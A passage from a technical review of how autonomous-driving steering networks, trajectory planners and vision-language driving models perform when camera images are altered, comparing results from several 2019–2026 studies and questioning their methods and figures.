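| Red, green, blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hue, saturation, value | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Blur, noise, distortion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

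The results for these effects are fairly regular, although Villarreal and colleagues see no well-defined pattern in the experiment as a whole. Leaving hue, saturation and value changes out of training reduces accuracy the most on three datasets and practically ties for the largest reduction on Waymo. Only this group contains alterations that lighten or darken all three primary colours together, as fog and snow do. The result is consistent with both networks depending strongly on brightness. However, the experiment measures what a network learns from a group of alterations, not how much each one disturbs an ordinary network.

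Later work covers changes outside the nine factors. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2023) deals with the tilt of a dashboard camera when the car hits a pothole, using about 850,000 pictures from Audi and Honda. It places an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input, in front of NVIDIA's trained steering network, which stays unchanged. Training adjusts the autoencoder to bring the steering command for the tilted picture as close as possible to the command for the original. The original command is a reasonable target because the jolt tilts the camera without changing the car's course. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead fine-tuned DAVE-2 on altered images from a simulator, where an expert driving program supplied the correct command for each frame.

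## Driving in simulation with every camera frame altered

Shen et al. and Villarreal et al. scored their networks on recorded images, so steering errors never changed a car's path. In the 2025 benchmark by Lambertenghi et al., a network drove a simulated car in a closed loop while software altered every camera frame. This kind of test needs no reference steering angle, because success means reaching the end of the road.

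### Ten roads, five severities

Lambertenghi and colleagues found 38 kinds of image alteration in the literature and kept 32 of them. They trained one copy of DAVE-2 for the Udacity driving simulator and another for the simulator of Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. Both copies learned from a human driving on randomly generated roads. They were tested on ten hand-designed tracks, from nearly straight to very winding, and each copy completed all ten on unaltered frames. The researchers then ran each alteration at five severities on every track, for a total of 50 runs per alteration in each simulator.

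The software, called PerturbationDrive, has to finish altering each frame before the next one arrives. Donkey Car's simulator produces a frame every 33.3 milliseconds, and Udacity's produces one every 50. Most alterations took less than 10 milliseconds, but zoom blur took 95.6, so the team dropped it.

The team excluded rotation and shear because they may leave even a human with no valid steering command. That reason applies to strong versions, such as a rotation of 180 degrees, but not to a tilt of 3 degrees, which a loose camera mount could cause. The team kept translation and scaling, which also move the road within the picture. A mild rotation would have been just as easy to test, since the only criterion is whether the car completes the road.

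Limiting severity to what a person can still understand works well for blur and fog, which hide the road gradually. But a person can understand an image that has shifted a long way if some of the road is still visible, so this limit probably allows very large translations. A lower success rate for translation than for brightness may be partly due to this limit. Comparing the two simulators under the same alteration is safer than comparing different alterations.

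### Which gaps are larger than chance

The table shows the share of the 50 runs that the car completed, how many ended because the car left the road or ran out of time, and the jitter, a measure of unsteady driving explained below.

| Alteration | Udacity: completed | Off road / out of time | Jitter | Donkey Car: completed | Off road / out of time | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 / 0 | 2.8% | 100% | 0 / 0 | 2.5% |
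| Brightness | 92% | 3 / 1 | 12.2% | 96% | 2 / 0 | 10.4% |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 / 1 | 16.4% | 52% | 17 / 7 | 13.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 94% | 3 / 0 | 11.8% | 94% | 3 / 0 | 9.0% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 0 / 8 | 46.0% | 94% | 3 / 0 | 8.6% |
| Scaling | 70% | 5 / 10 | 24.6% | 46% | 15 / 12 | 15.0% |
| Translation | 20% | 29 / 11 | 22.2% | 64% | 18 / 0 | 11.4% |
| Greyscale | 66% | 13 / 4 | 32.0% | 88% | 6 / 0 | 11.8% |
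| Higher saturation | 68% | 11 / 5 | 22.4% | 46% | 0 / 27 | 6.2% |

If all 50 runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 percentage points between two success rates near 50 per cent, or 12 points between two rates near 90. The gaps for contrast (38 points) and translation (44) are far larger. The gap for scaling (24) is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and those for motion blur (10) and brightness (4) could easily be chance.

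The runs are not fully independent, because the same ten roads recur at every severity and a network that fails at a sharp bend once will probably fail there again. If the 50 runs carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the gaps for contrast and translation would still be about three standard errors wide, but the gap for scaling could be due to chance.

The same architecture responded differently to the same transformations in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. In Udacity, contrast did little harm, while translation stopped the car on four runs out of five. In Donkey Car, contrast caused more failures than translation.

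### Off the road, out of time or badly steered

A run times out if the car has not finished after 200 seconds. Timeouts mostly reflect the throttle, which the network also controls. When the software raised the saturation in Donkey Car, 27 runs timed out and the car never left the road. All eight motion-blur failures in Udacity were timeouts.

Counting only the runs that ended off the road is a better measure of the steering. The gap for contrast remains clear, with 4 departures in Udacity and 17 in Donkey Car. The gap for translation, with 29 departures in Udacity and 18 in Donkey Car, is much less clear than in the success rates, which were 20 and 64 per cent.

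Translation can make a car leave the road even if the network steers exactly as it learned to. If a network steers to keep the lane in its usual place in the image, shifting every image sideways will make the car settle to one side of the lane centre. A large enough shift will make it settle outside the lane.

The throttle can also contribute to departures. With Poisson noise, a random graininess, the car completed all 50 runs in Udacity but averaged 50 seconds instead of 97, so it drove almost twice as fast. In the drift formula of Ghalan and colleagues, doubling the speed makes the same steering error move the car four times as far sideways in the same time.

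The finishing times are not entirely reliable. In Udacity, successful runs averaged 221 seconds with scaling and 324 seconds with translation, although any run longer than 200 seconds should have counted as a failure. Either the time limit or the averages must differ from the paper's description, so the timeout counts are less certain than the counts of departures.

A car can also steer poorly and still complete a run. Jitter measures how fast the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to lane width, and the paper averages it over successful runs only. Motion blur in Udacity never made the car leave the road, but it raised jitter from 2.8 to 46 per cent. In Donkey Car, jitter under motion blur was only 8.6 per cent.

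Every alteration at least tripled jitter in Udacity, even black zigzag lines, which did not stop the car from completing every run. Part of the increase may come from the time taken to process each frame, because a delay between receiving an image and steering tends to make a car weave. In a later part of the study, the simulator drew fog, rain and darkness itself, so the frames needed no extra processing. Jitter then stayed between 2.6 and 4.2 per cent, although the car failed on about two-thirds of the roads. That network had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. A run in which the software processes each frame for the usual time but returns it unchanged would show how much of the jitter comes from the delay.

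### Vehicle dynamics or different pictures

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that failures were more common in Udacity because it simulates wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car uses a kinematic model, which calculates the car's next position directly from its current movement and the command. If a car can slide, a small steering error may well grow into a larger one.

The full results have 33 rows, with higher and lower saturation listed separately. Udacity has the lower success rate in 23 of them and Donkey Car in eight, including contrast, scaling and higher saturation. Contrast lowers the success rate by 10 points in Udacity and 48 in Donkey Car, so the differences cannot all arise because Udacity's car is less tolerant of steering errors. Vehicle dynamics could explain such a reversal only if each simulator's car were sensitive to a different kind of steering error, and the paper offers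 no evidence of that.

The two copies of DAVE-2 were also trained on different images, so they have different weights. Colour changes are a useful test of the effect, because converting an image to grey removes the same kind of information in both simulators. Greyscale lowered performance by 34 points in Udacity and 12 in Donkey Car. A false-colour filter, which swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, lowered it by 76 and 18 points. The Udacity network seems to have relied much more on particular colours to find the road.

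Steering networks don't have to depend on colour like this. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, converted real road pictures to a single colour and found that the commands of three steering models trained on real roads changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. A simulated road with a few uniform colours may make it easier for a network to steer by colour alone, though nobody tested this here.

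Differences in the pictures and training data therefore explain the reversals better than vehicle dynamics do, though the dynamics may still account for some of Udacity's extra failures. The frame rates also differ, so the Donkey Car network can correct itself more often. A tester could separate these causes by feeding altered recordings from each simulator to its network and comparing the steering commands without moving a car. The paper reports only closed-loop results for DAVE-2.

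### Segmentation with SegFormer

The benchmark also includes an open-loop test of a different network, SegFormer, a vision transformer that assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or building. The test measures intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. SegFormer scored 0.66 on unaltered pictures from a synthetic driving dataset.

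Changes in brightness and contrast hardly affected it, and its score stayed at or above 0.65 at every severity. The strongest Gaussian blur lowered the score to 0.46 and the strongest motion blur to 0.58. Gaussian noise lowered it further, to 0.23, yet the DAVE-2 copies completed 86 and 98 per cent of their runs with that kind of noise.

These differences should not be attributed to the transformer design, because the two networks performed different tasks. Segmentation requires an exact outline of every object, including small and distant ones, and blur erases those outlines, whereas a car can follow its lane with a much rougher idea of where the road edge is. The networks were also trained on different images, and only DAVE-2 had the chance to correct an error in the next frame.

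### Fine-tuning on altered frames

For the retraining experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a new copy of DAVE-2 for Udacity on data from an expert driving program, which knows the course of the road and the car's position on it. While this copy drove on two new roads with altered frames, the expert program ran in the background and recorded the command it would have given at each moment. The researchers then trained the copy for one more pass on the altered frames to produce the fine-tuned version.

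Both versions then drove on test roads in the simulator's own weather. The paper mentions 15 roads, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14, so the table uses 14.

| Conditions | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 (64%) | 11 (78%) |
| Fog | 2 (14%) | 8 (57%) |
| Rain | 6 (42%) | 11 (78%) |
| Snow | 5 (35%) | 11 (78%) |
| Dawn | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
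| Moonshine | 3 (21%) | 11 (78%) |
| Starry night | 3 (21%) | 11 (78%) |
| Dark and overcast | 7 (50%) | 12 (85%) |

In the last row, the paper gives the original success rate as 5 per cent. It also lists seven failures, which would make the rate 50 per cent, so the 5 is probably a misprint. The paper's claim of an improvement of up to 80 points depends on the 5 per cent figure. Without it, the largest gain is 57 points, for moonshine and starry night.

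Fine-tuning raised the number of completed runs from 43 to 84 out of 112. With only 14 roads per condition, the individual gains are uncertain, but completions rose in all eight conditions.

It is less clear that the altered pictures caused the improvement. The original network was driving while the program collected the new frames, so whenever it drifted towards the edge of the lane, the expert's commands recorded how to steer back. NVIDIA's shifted training pictures had served the same purpose for the first DAVE-2. The new frames also came from two new roads, and the fine-tuned network did slightly better even in unaltered conditions. Comparing it with a second network fine-tuned on unaltered frames from the same roads would show how much the alterations contributed. The fog test was also not entirely new to the network, because the alterations in the first experiment include artificial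 fog and snow.

Jitter in unaltered conditions rose from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent after fine-tuning. Some of that increase may come from the harder roads, because the average includes a road only if the car completes it.

### When open-loop error predicts a failure

Closed-loop tests are slow. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate a single scenario, so testers would save a lot of work if errors on recorded pictures predicted which runs will fail.

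The same team first examined this in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019). They tested Chauffeur and Autumn, another entry in the Udacity competition, in 50 scenarios created in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In the open-loop test, each model received images recorded while the simulator's autopilot drove, and failed if its average steering error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the model drove the car itself and failed if it strayed about a metre from the lane centre. The pass-or-fail results of the two tests differed in 44 per cent of scenarios for Autumn and 34 per cent for Chauffeur.

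The 2021 study added a third model, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios:

| Model | Both passed | Both failed | Only closed-loop failed | Only open-loop failed | Verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

The open-loop test caught only 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures, about a third. The car also failed in 74 of the 76 scenarios where the open-loop test showed a failure, but this is less impressive given that the models failed in 83 per cent of all scenarios.

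Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed failures to small errors that accumulate. In one scenario, the error on every recorded picture was below 1 degree, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres when the model drove. The autopilot stays in its lane, so its pictures never show the view from the lane's edge, where the model ends up after a series of small errors.

The 2.5-degree limit may also be too generous. The team chose it as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, which is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But if the front wheels stay turned 2.5 degrees too far, the car keeps turning. With the wheelbase of Ghalan and colleagues' simulated car, it would drift about 3.7 metres in the same time, and an error of 0.7 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. The team reports the same overall conclusion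 with a limit of 1.25 degrees, but that is still above 0.7.

They also looked for rules, based on properties such as the weather or the shape of the road, to predict when a tester can safely use the open-loop verdict. No rule predicted agreement between the two verdicts with more than 71 per cent accuracy, and the rules varied between models. On curved roads, the verdicts differed 95 per cent of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur.

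In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) suspected that averaging a model's error over a whole drive hides the errors that matter. If a model is off by 0.5 degrees for 27 seconds and by 6 degrees for the last 3, its average error is about 1 degree, so it would pass the open-loop test even though it drove off the road.

The researchers trained Autumn and Chauffeur for Donkey Car, both in the simulator and on a physical car that drove around an 11-metre track printed on a mat. They applied 18 kinds of image corruption during driving, and every run ended off the road. For each failure, they took the 63 frames from the 3 seconds before the car left the road. For each frame, they searched the training data for the most similar picture from the same part of the track and used its steering angle as the reference.

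Measured this way, the error was high when the car failed and low when it drove safely in 94 per cent of simulator cases for Autumn and 100 per cent for Chauffeur. On the physical car, the figures were 83 per cent for Autumn and 86 per cent for Chauffeur. When Stocco and colleagues instead averaged the error over the whole drive, as Ul Haq's team had done, the simulator test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

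Most of the false alarms on the physical car seem to come from a difference in driving style. In one right-hand bend, the human driver steered about 10 degrees and the network 16. Elsewhere, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human did. Both count as errors, but the car stayed on the track.

These results support the idea that open-loop error predicts failure if it is large, lasts long enough and comes from pictures the car would really see, but they don't yet let testers skip the closed-loop test. Stocco and colleagues could select the last 3 seconds only because they already knew where the car had failed. All their safe drives also used unaltered pictures, so a method that only detected corrupted pictures would have scored just as well. The experiment included no drives with blurred or darkened pictures in which the car didn't fail. Those drives are the difficult case,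 and most of the blur and brightness runs in Lambertenghi's benchmark were of this kind.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems that plan a whole path, also finds that tests on recorded driving disagree with closed-loop tests, and gives four reasons. Recorded pictures show the road from the expert's positions, and scoring against the expert penalises other valid choices. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator's physics, which may have affected the results in Udacity and Donkey Car too.

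*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores from NAVSIM, which rates the safety of paths planned on recorded drives, with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test. According to the survey, such comparisons show that safety-based scores predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the expert's path does, but some systems still rank differently in closed-loop tests.

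Some tests combine the two approaches. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car receives newly simulated camera images as it moves, while the other vehicles repeat recorded journeys. For lane keeping, where other traffic matters less, such a test would show how steering errors accumulate.

Closed-loop scores need checking as well. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether a comfort check taken from the nuPlan benchmark still measures what it should when Bench2Drive uses it. The check is based on acceleration, turning rate and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). The jitter figures for DAVE-2 are open to similar doubt because they cover only completed runs and may include the effect of processing delays.

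## Trajectory planners and vision-language driving models tested in 2025 and 2026

DAVE-2 and the DeepTest models turn front-camera images into a command for the present moment. The systems tested in 2025 and 2026 instead plan a path several seconds ahead, and most of them receive the car's own speed along with the images. This makes their robustness harder to interpret. A planned path may stay the same when an image is darkened because the network still recognises the road, or because it was barely using the image.

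### From a steering command to a planned path

An end-to-end planner typically takes images from several cameras around the car, along with data about the car's own motion, such as its speed or recent positions. Some systems add LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The planner outputs a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. Vision-language models work with text as well as images, and some output a written description of the scene or explanation of their decision before the path.

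Path error, or L2 distance, is the average distance in metres between the planned waypoints and the positions the human driver reached at the same times:

path error = (1/T) × Σ √((x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²)

The path error depends on speed as well as steering. If the recorded car drives straight on at 10 metres per second and the planner chooses the same line at 9, the plan falls 1, 2 and 3 metres short after one, two and three seconds. The average path error is then 2 metres, although the steering is perfect.

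Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user, given where the recorded traffic went. Both measures normally come from open-loop tests.

Studies also average these scores in different ways, so scores can be safely compared only within a study. For example, two of the studies below test UniAD, a planner from 2023, on unaltered pictures from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Its path error is 0.94 metres in one and 0.66 metres in the other.

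### Six planners under brightness, noise, fog and snow

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed a method that adjusts a planner while it runs. To measure its benefit, they also ran six planners without it on altered nuScenes images. The table gives the results for these unadjusted planners at the highest of five severities, with path error in metres followed by the percentage collision rate in brackets. Brightness and noise are single transformations, but the artificial fog and snow each change several properties of an image at once.

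| Planner | Unaltered | Brightness | Noise | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 (1.61) | 4.06 (2.42) | 5.29 (5.13) | 5.77 (5.38) | 7.69 (6.58) |
| UniAD | 0.94 (0.29) | 0.98 (0.33) | 1.38 (0.95) | 1.03 (0.32) | 1.18 (0.97) |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.31) | 0.63 (0.12) | 0.97 (0.44) |
| SparseDrive | about 0.6 (0.08) | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.78 (about 0.4) | 0.63 (0.12) | 0.85 (0.49) |
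| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.75 (0.20) | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.62 (0.12) | 1.03 (0.40) |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 (0.18) | 0.66 (0.26) | 0.65 (0.25) | 0.64 (0.36) | 0.64 (0.53) |

SparseDrive's unaltered and noise figures are calculated from the study's recovery percentages and a separate noise test. The main noise comparison scores this planner only at the end of each period, which gives 1.13 metres unaltered and 1.50 with noise, so those two figures aren't comparable with the others.

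The six planners differ in which alterations harm them most. Snow raises path error most in four of them, noise in UniAD, and brightness in CoIRL-AD. For ST-P3, fog adds 2.49 metres of error and brightness adds 0.78, but for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, brightness is clearly worse than fog. All six received the same alterations, so this reversal is a real difference between the planners.

Contrast may do more harm than brightness. Fang and colleagues tested every planner except CoIRL-AD with a contrast change that grew more severe over ten frames and eased over the next ten. Path error reached 6.82 metres for ST-P3, 1.24 metres for UniAD, and 0.82 or 0.83 metres for SparseDrive, DiffusionDrive and DistillDrive. The results for ST-P3 and UniAD are safer evidence, because some of the other figures may have been copied by mistake. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive have identical path errors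 after one, two and three seconds, and DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive have identical collision rates.

Path error and collision rate also do not always change together. Snow raises CoIRL-AD's path error by only 0.01 metres, but its collision rate nearly triples, from 0.18 to 0.53 per cent. In a set of 6,000 frames, that would mean about 21 more collisions, and such small counts fluctuate. In another experiment in the study, on a small set of scenes with close interaction between vehicles, a version of SparseDrive trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 1.15 per cent on unaltered pictures and 0.19 per cent on brightened ones. That drop is probably due to chance rather than to safer planning.

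The same noise lowered the scores of seven planners by 1.0 to 13.5 points on NAVSIM's 100-point scale. DriveVLA-W0 lost 1.0 point, while DiffusionDrive lost 9.9. The wide spread between planners is therefore not limited to path error or to nuScenes.

### Ordinary planners and vision-language planners compared

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, compared two ordinary planners, UniAD and VAD, with planners built on a vision-language model. They rebuilt two published designs, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same underlying model as their own RoboDriveVLM, so the results may not apply to the original versions. They tested each alteration on 5,689 nuScenes frames. The table gives path error in metres, averaged over three severity levels.

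| Planner | Unaltered | Darker | Brighter | Motion | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
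| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The "motion" transformation uses zoom factors, so it resembles blur from a zooming lens more than blur from sideways shake. Of the three single transformations, it harms UniAD and VAD most, while darkness harms DriveVLM and both versions of RoboDriveVLM most. UniAD's error rises by 79 per cent with motion and 27 per cent in darkness, while the camera-only RoboDriveVLM's rises by 23 per cent with motion and 51 per cent in darkness.

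The averages also hide a sharp threshold. With all sensors, RoboDriveVLM has path errors of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.91 metres at the three darkness settings, an average of 0.57. The first two settings have almost no effect, but the third more than doubles the error.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-driven planners are more robust to altered sensor data, mainly because UniAD's collision rate rose to as much as 908 per cent of its rate on unaltered data. That original rate was only 0.13 per cent, or about seven frames. Measuring robustness as a ratio can make a planner that already collides often on clear images look robust. In darkness, UniAD's collision rate was 0.35 per cent, still lower than DriveVLM's 0.50 per cent and OpenEMMA's 0.55 per cent.

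OpenEMMA's path error is suspiciously uniform, at 1.08 to 1.10 metres for all six image alterations, compared with 0.95 on unaltered pictures. The study also tested garbled text instructions with unaltered pictures, and the error was 1.06 to 1.10 metres. The altered pictures alone therefore can't explain the increase, and the unaltered score may come from a slightly different set-up. In the rebuilt OpenEMMA, the step that predicts the path receives past speeds, past curvatures and written descriptions of the scene, but not the picture, so blur or darkness can affect the path only by changing those descriptions.

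### A planner that explains its path

Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, generates a short explanation along with a path of 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested it on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios under eight conditions. They altered all camera views together and counted an explanation as changed if any word differed.

The table gives path error in metres for the main experiment and for a second set of runs, which served as the reference in a test of how useful the explanations were. "Large shift" is the share of paths that moved by more than a threshold explained below.

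| Condition | Path error | Path error, second runs | Large shift | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.00 | 2.01 | – | – |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Noise, 10 units | 2.01 | 2.02 | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Noise, 30 units | 2.07 | 1.97 | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Noise, 50 units | 2.16 | 2.10 | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, 70 units | 2.30 | 2.23 | 70.6% | 52.7% |
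| Light fog | 2.06 | 2.02 | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 2.09 | 47.3% | 33.8% |

The strongest noise moves the path most by every measure. The order of the milder conditions is much less certain, because the two sets of runs differ by up to 0.10 metres for the same condition. In the second set, noise of 30 units gives a lower error than unaltered pictures.

Darkening and brightening each add about 0.06 metres to the path error, but darkening shifts many more paths. A path or steering command can change without becoming less accurate.

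Priyadershi and Frtunikj set the threshold for a large shift at a deviation of 5 metres. They define deviation as the L2 norm of the difference between the whole paths, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 waypoints, rather than the usual average distance. If every waypoint moves by d, the deviation is 8d, so 5 metres corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 metres at each one. Their other figures fit this reading, since the deviation averages about 10 metres over all eight conditions, whereas the average distance between two paths cannot exceed the sum of their errors, about 4.1 metres. Their remark that a deviation of 5 metres is enough to cross several lanes therefore doesn't follow.

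The stated reasoning tends to change when the path does. The path deviation averages 4.1 metres when the explanation stays the same and 21.8 metres when it changes, or roughly 0.5 and 2.7 metres per waypoint. In one example, the explanation is at first that the car is keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. With strong noise, it becomes that nothing needs attention and the car will continue in its lane.

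Across the eight conditions, the share of changed explanations correlates with the average deviation at 0.99. For individual scenarios, the correlation is 0.53, so a changed explanation is an imperfect warning sign. Neither correlation shows that the explanation controls the path, since the explanation and the path may both depend on the same misread image.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the model picks words partly at random. The researchers used the same random seed for each run, so identical pictures produce identical output, but a tiny change in the picture can still change one word, after which the rest of the text may diverge. The weakest noise changed 18 per cent of explanations while adding only 0.01 metres to the path error. Running the unaltered pictures twice with different seeds would give a baseline for such changes, but the study reports no such comparison.

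### Answering questions about altered pictures

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models by asking them questions rather than having them plan paths. This shows whether a model still recognises what is in a picture, but not whether it would drive differently. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as how many objects of a certain kind are present.

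| Model | Unaltered | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

Glare harms the three general-purpose models most. It adds a bright spot at a random place in the image, and at the strongest setting a disc about 540 pixels across turns pure white. The motion blur averages 15 to 34 pixels along a horizontal line, and the lens occlusion blurs two to four oval patches. Alpamayo-1.5 does worst with lens occlusion, but its scores for glare, motion blur and occlusion are within 1.5 points of each other, which is too close to rank them firmly with this number of questions.

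DriveFusionQA, which its developers trained specifically on questions about driving, scores slightly higher with each type of alteration than it does on the original images. The gains are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that the model gets little information from the clear images.

The models' confidence doesn't fall when the pictures get worse. Under glare, Qwen3.5's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grows from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points, about as much as its accuracy falls. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found something similar in Alpamayo R1, whose explanations described the lane ahead as clear just as firmly with damaged pictures as with clean ones.

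### When a steady path means an unused image

A planner that ignored its cameras would look perfectly robust in all these tests, because altering the images could not change its path. It might even look competent, since on a straight road in steady traffic, a car that keeps its current speed and direction will end up close to where the human driver went.

The test of Alpamayo R1 includes a baseline of this kind. It extends the car's current velocity in a straight line, with no steering or braking, and has a path error of 6.32 metres, compared with the model's 2.00. The model clearly uses more than the current velocity, but some of the difference may come from the car's recent motion rather than the camera images. The model receives both, and recent motion can reveal that the car is already turning or braking. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the model with learned predictors such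 as AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own motion without camera images, but leave this to future work.

Replacing every picture with a blank one would measure the cameras' contribution more directly. A tester could then calculate how much of that contribution an alteration destroys:

share lost = (error when altered − error when unaltered) / (error when blank − error when unaltered)

The strongest noise adds 0.30 metres to Alpamayo R1's path error. Without the model's error on blank pictures for comparison, this small rise doesn't prove that it handles noise well. If blank pictures gave an error of 6.32 metres, as the constant-velocity baseline does, the noise would remove only 7 per cent of the cameras' contribution. If the model could keep the error to 2.50 metres from recent motion alone, the noise would remove 60 per cent.

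RoboDriveVLM's darkest setting comes closest to a test with the images removed. The path error rises from 0.39 to 0.91 metres and the collision rate from 0.14 to 0.46 per cent. Darkness does not affect the LiDAR or radar data, so this planner evidently needs its cameras. CoIRL-AD's dependence on camera images is the most doubtful, since no alteration raises its path error by more than 0.03 metres. Its higher collision rate in snow suggests that the images have some influence, but measuring how much would require a test with blank images.

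Fang and colleagues blurred the pictures and falsified the car's measured position and heading at the same time, which gives indirect evidence of how much each planner relies on the car's own motion data. For UniAD, even the mildest combination, with typical errors of 0.2 metres and half a degree, raised path error from 0.94 to 1.62 metres, a larger increase than the strongest snow caused. For ST-P3, a stronger combination gave a path error of 3.94 metres, well below its error in fog or snow. UniAD appears to rely more on its motion data and ST-P3 more on its pictures, though the blur contributes to both results and the false positions enter the two planners differently.

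Additional sensors can also keep a planned path steady. Brightening the pictures raises RoboDriveVLM's error by 0.13 metres when it uses only cameras, but by 0.02 metres when it also uses LiDAR and radar. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that shifts its reliance from the camera to LiDAR when the camera picture is damaged. As the damage increased to 90 per cent, the average weight on camera data fell from 0.50 to 0.38 and the weight on LiDAR rose from 0.25 to 0.34. The driving tests used a randomly chosen fault for each route, so they don't show which single transformation does the most harm.

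Averages over all kinds of driving obscure the situations in which a planner most needs its cameras. On unaltered images, Alpamayo R1 has its lowest error, 1.75 metres, when following another vehicle, but the strongest noise raises that error by 0.34 metres. The same noise adds 0.36 metres at stop signals and only 0.14 metres when the car is passing another vehicle. The planner needs its cameras to detect that the vehicle ahead has started to brake or that a light has turned red, because the car's own speed doesn't show either.

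The effect of an alteration also depends on the task when models answer questions. On questions from the French driving theory test, no alteration lowered any of the five models' accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.6 points higher with glare. On the questions about nuScenes scenes, glare lowered the same model's score by 12.6 points. Many theory questions probably allow a good guess from general knowledge of driving, whereas counting the cars in a scene requires the picture. Mammen and colleagues cite DriveBench, an earlier benchmark with 15 kinds of image damage, in which vision-language models also relied considerably on such knowledge when the picture was poor.

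## Fully connected, convolutional and transformer steering models compared

The planners tested in 2025 and 2026 differ in size, training data, sensors and layers, so their results can't show how much the type of network matters. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) compares a fully connected network, a CNN and a ViT trained on the same recorded drives. Each network drove a simulated car in unfamiliar conditions.

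These conditions are changes of scene, season, weather, time of day and traffic, not operations on an image. A night drive, for example, is darker than a daytime one, but it also has headlights, street lamps and deep shadows. The study is therefore evidence about the effect of architecture, but it can't be used to rank the effects of brightness, blur and rotation.

### One familiar condition and fifteen unfamiliar ones

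Like NVIDIA's simulator for DAVE-2, the VISTA simulator builds its camera views from real recorded drives. All the networks in the table below learned from 14 drives on rural roads in dry summer daylight, with other cars present. The fifteen test conditions differ from these training conditions in one, two or three respects. Each test consists of 100 episodes of up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 frames per second.

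The table gives success in per cent. A dash marks a figure that the paper's text doesn't state.

| Network | Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All 15 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | – | – | – | – | 36.9 |
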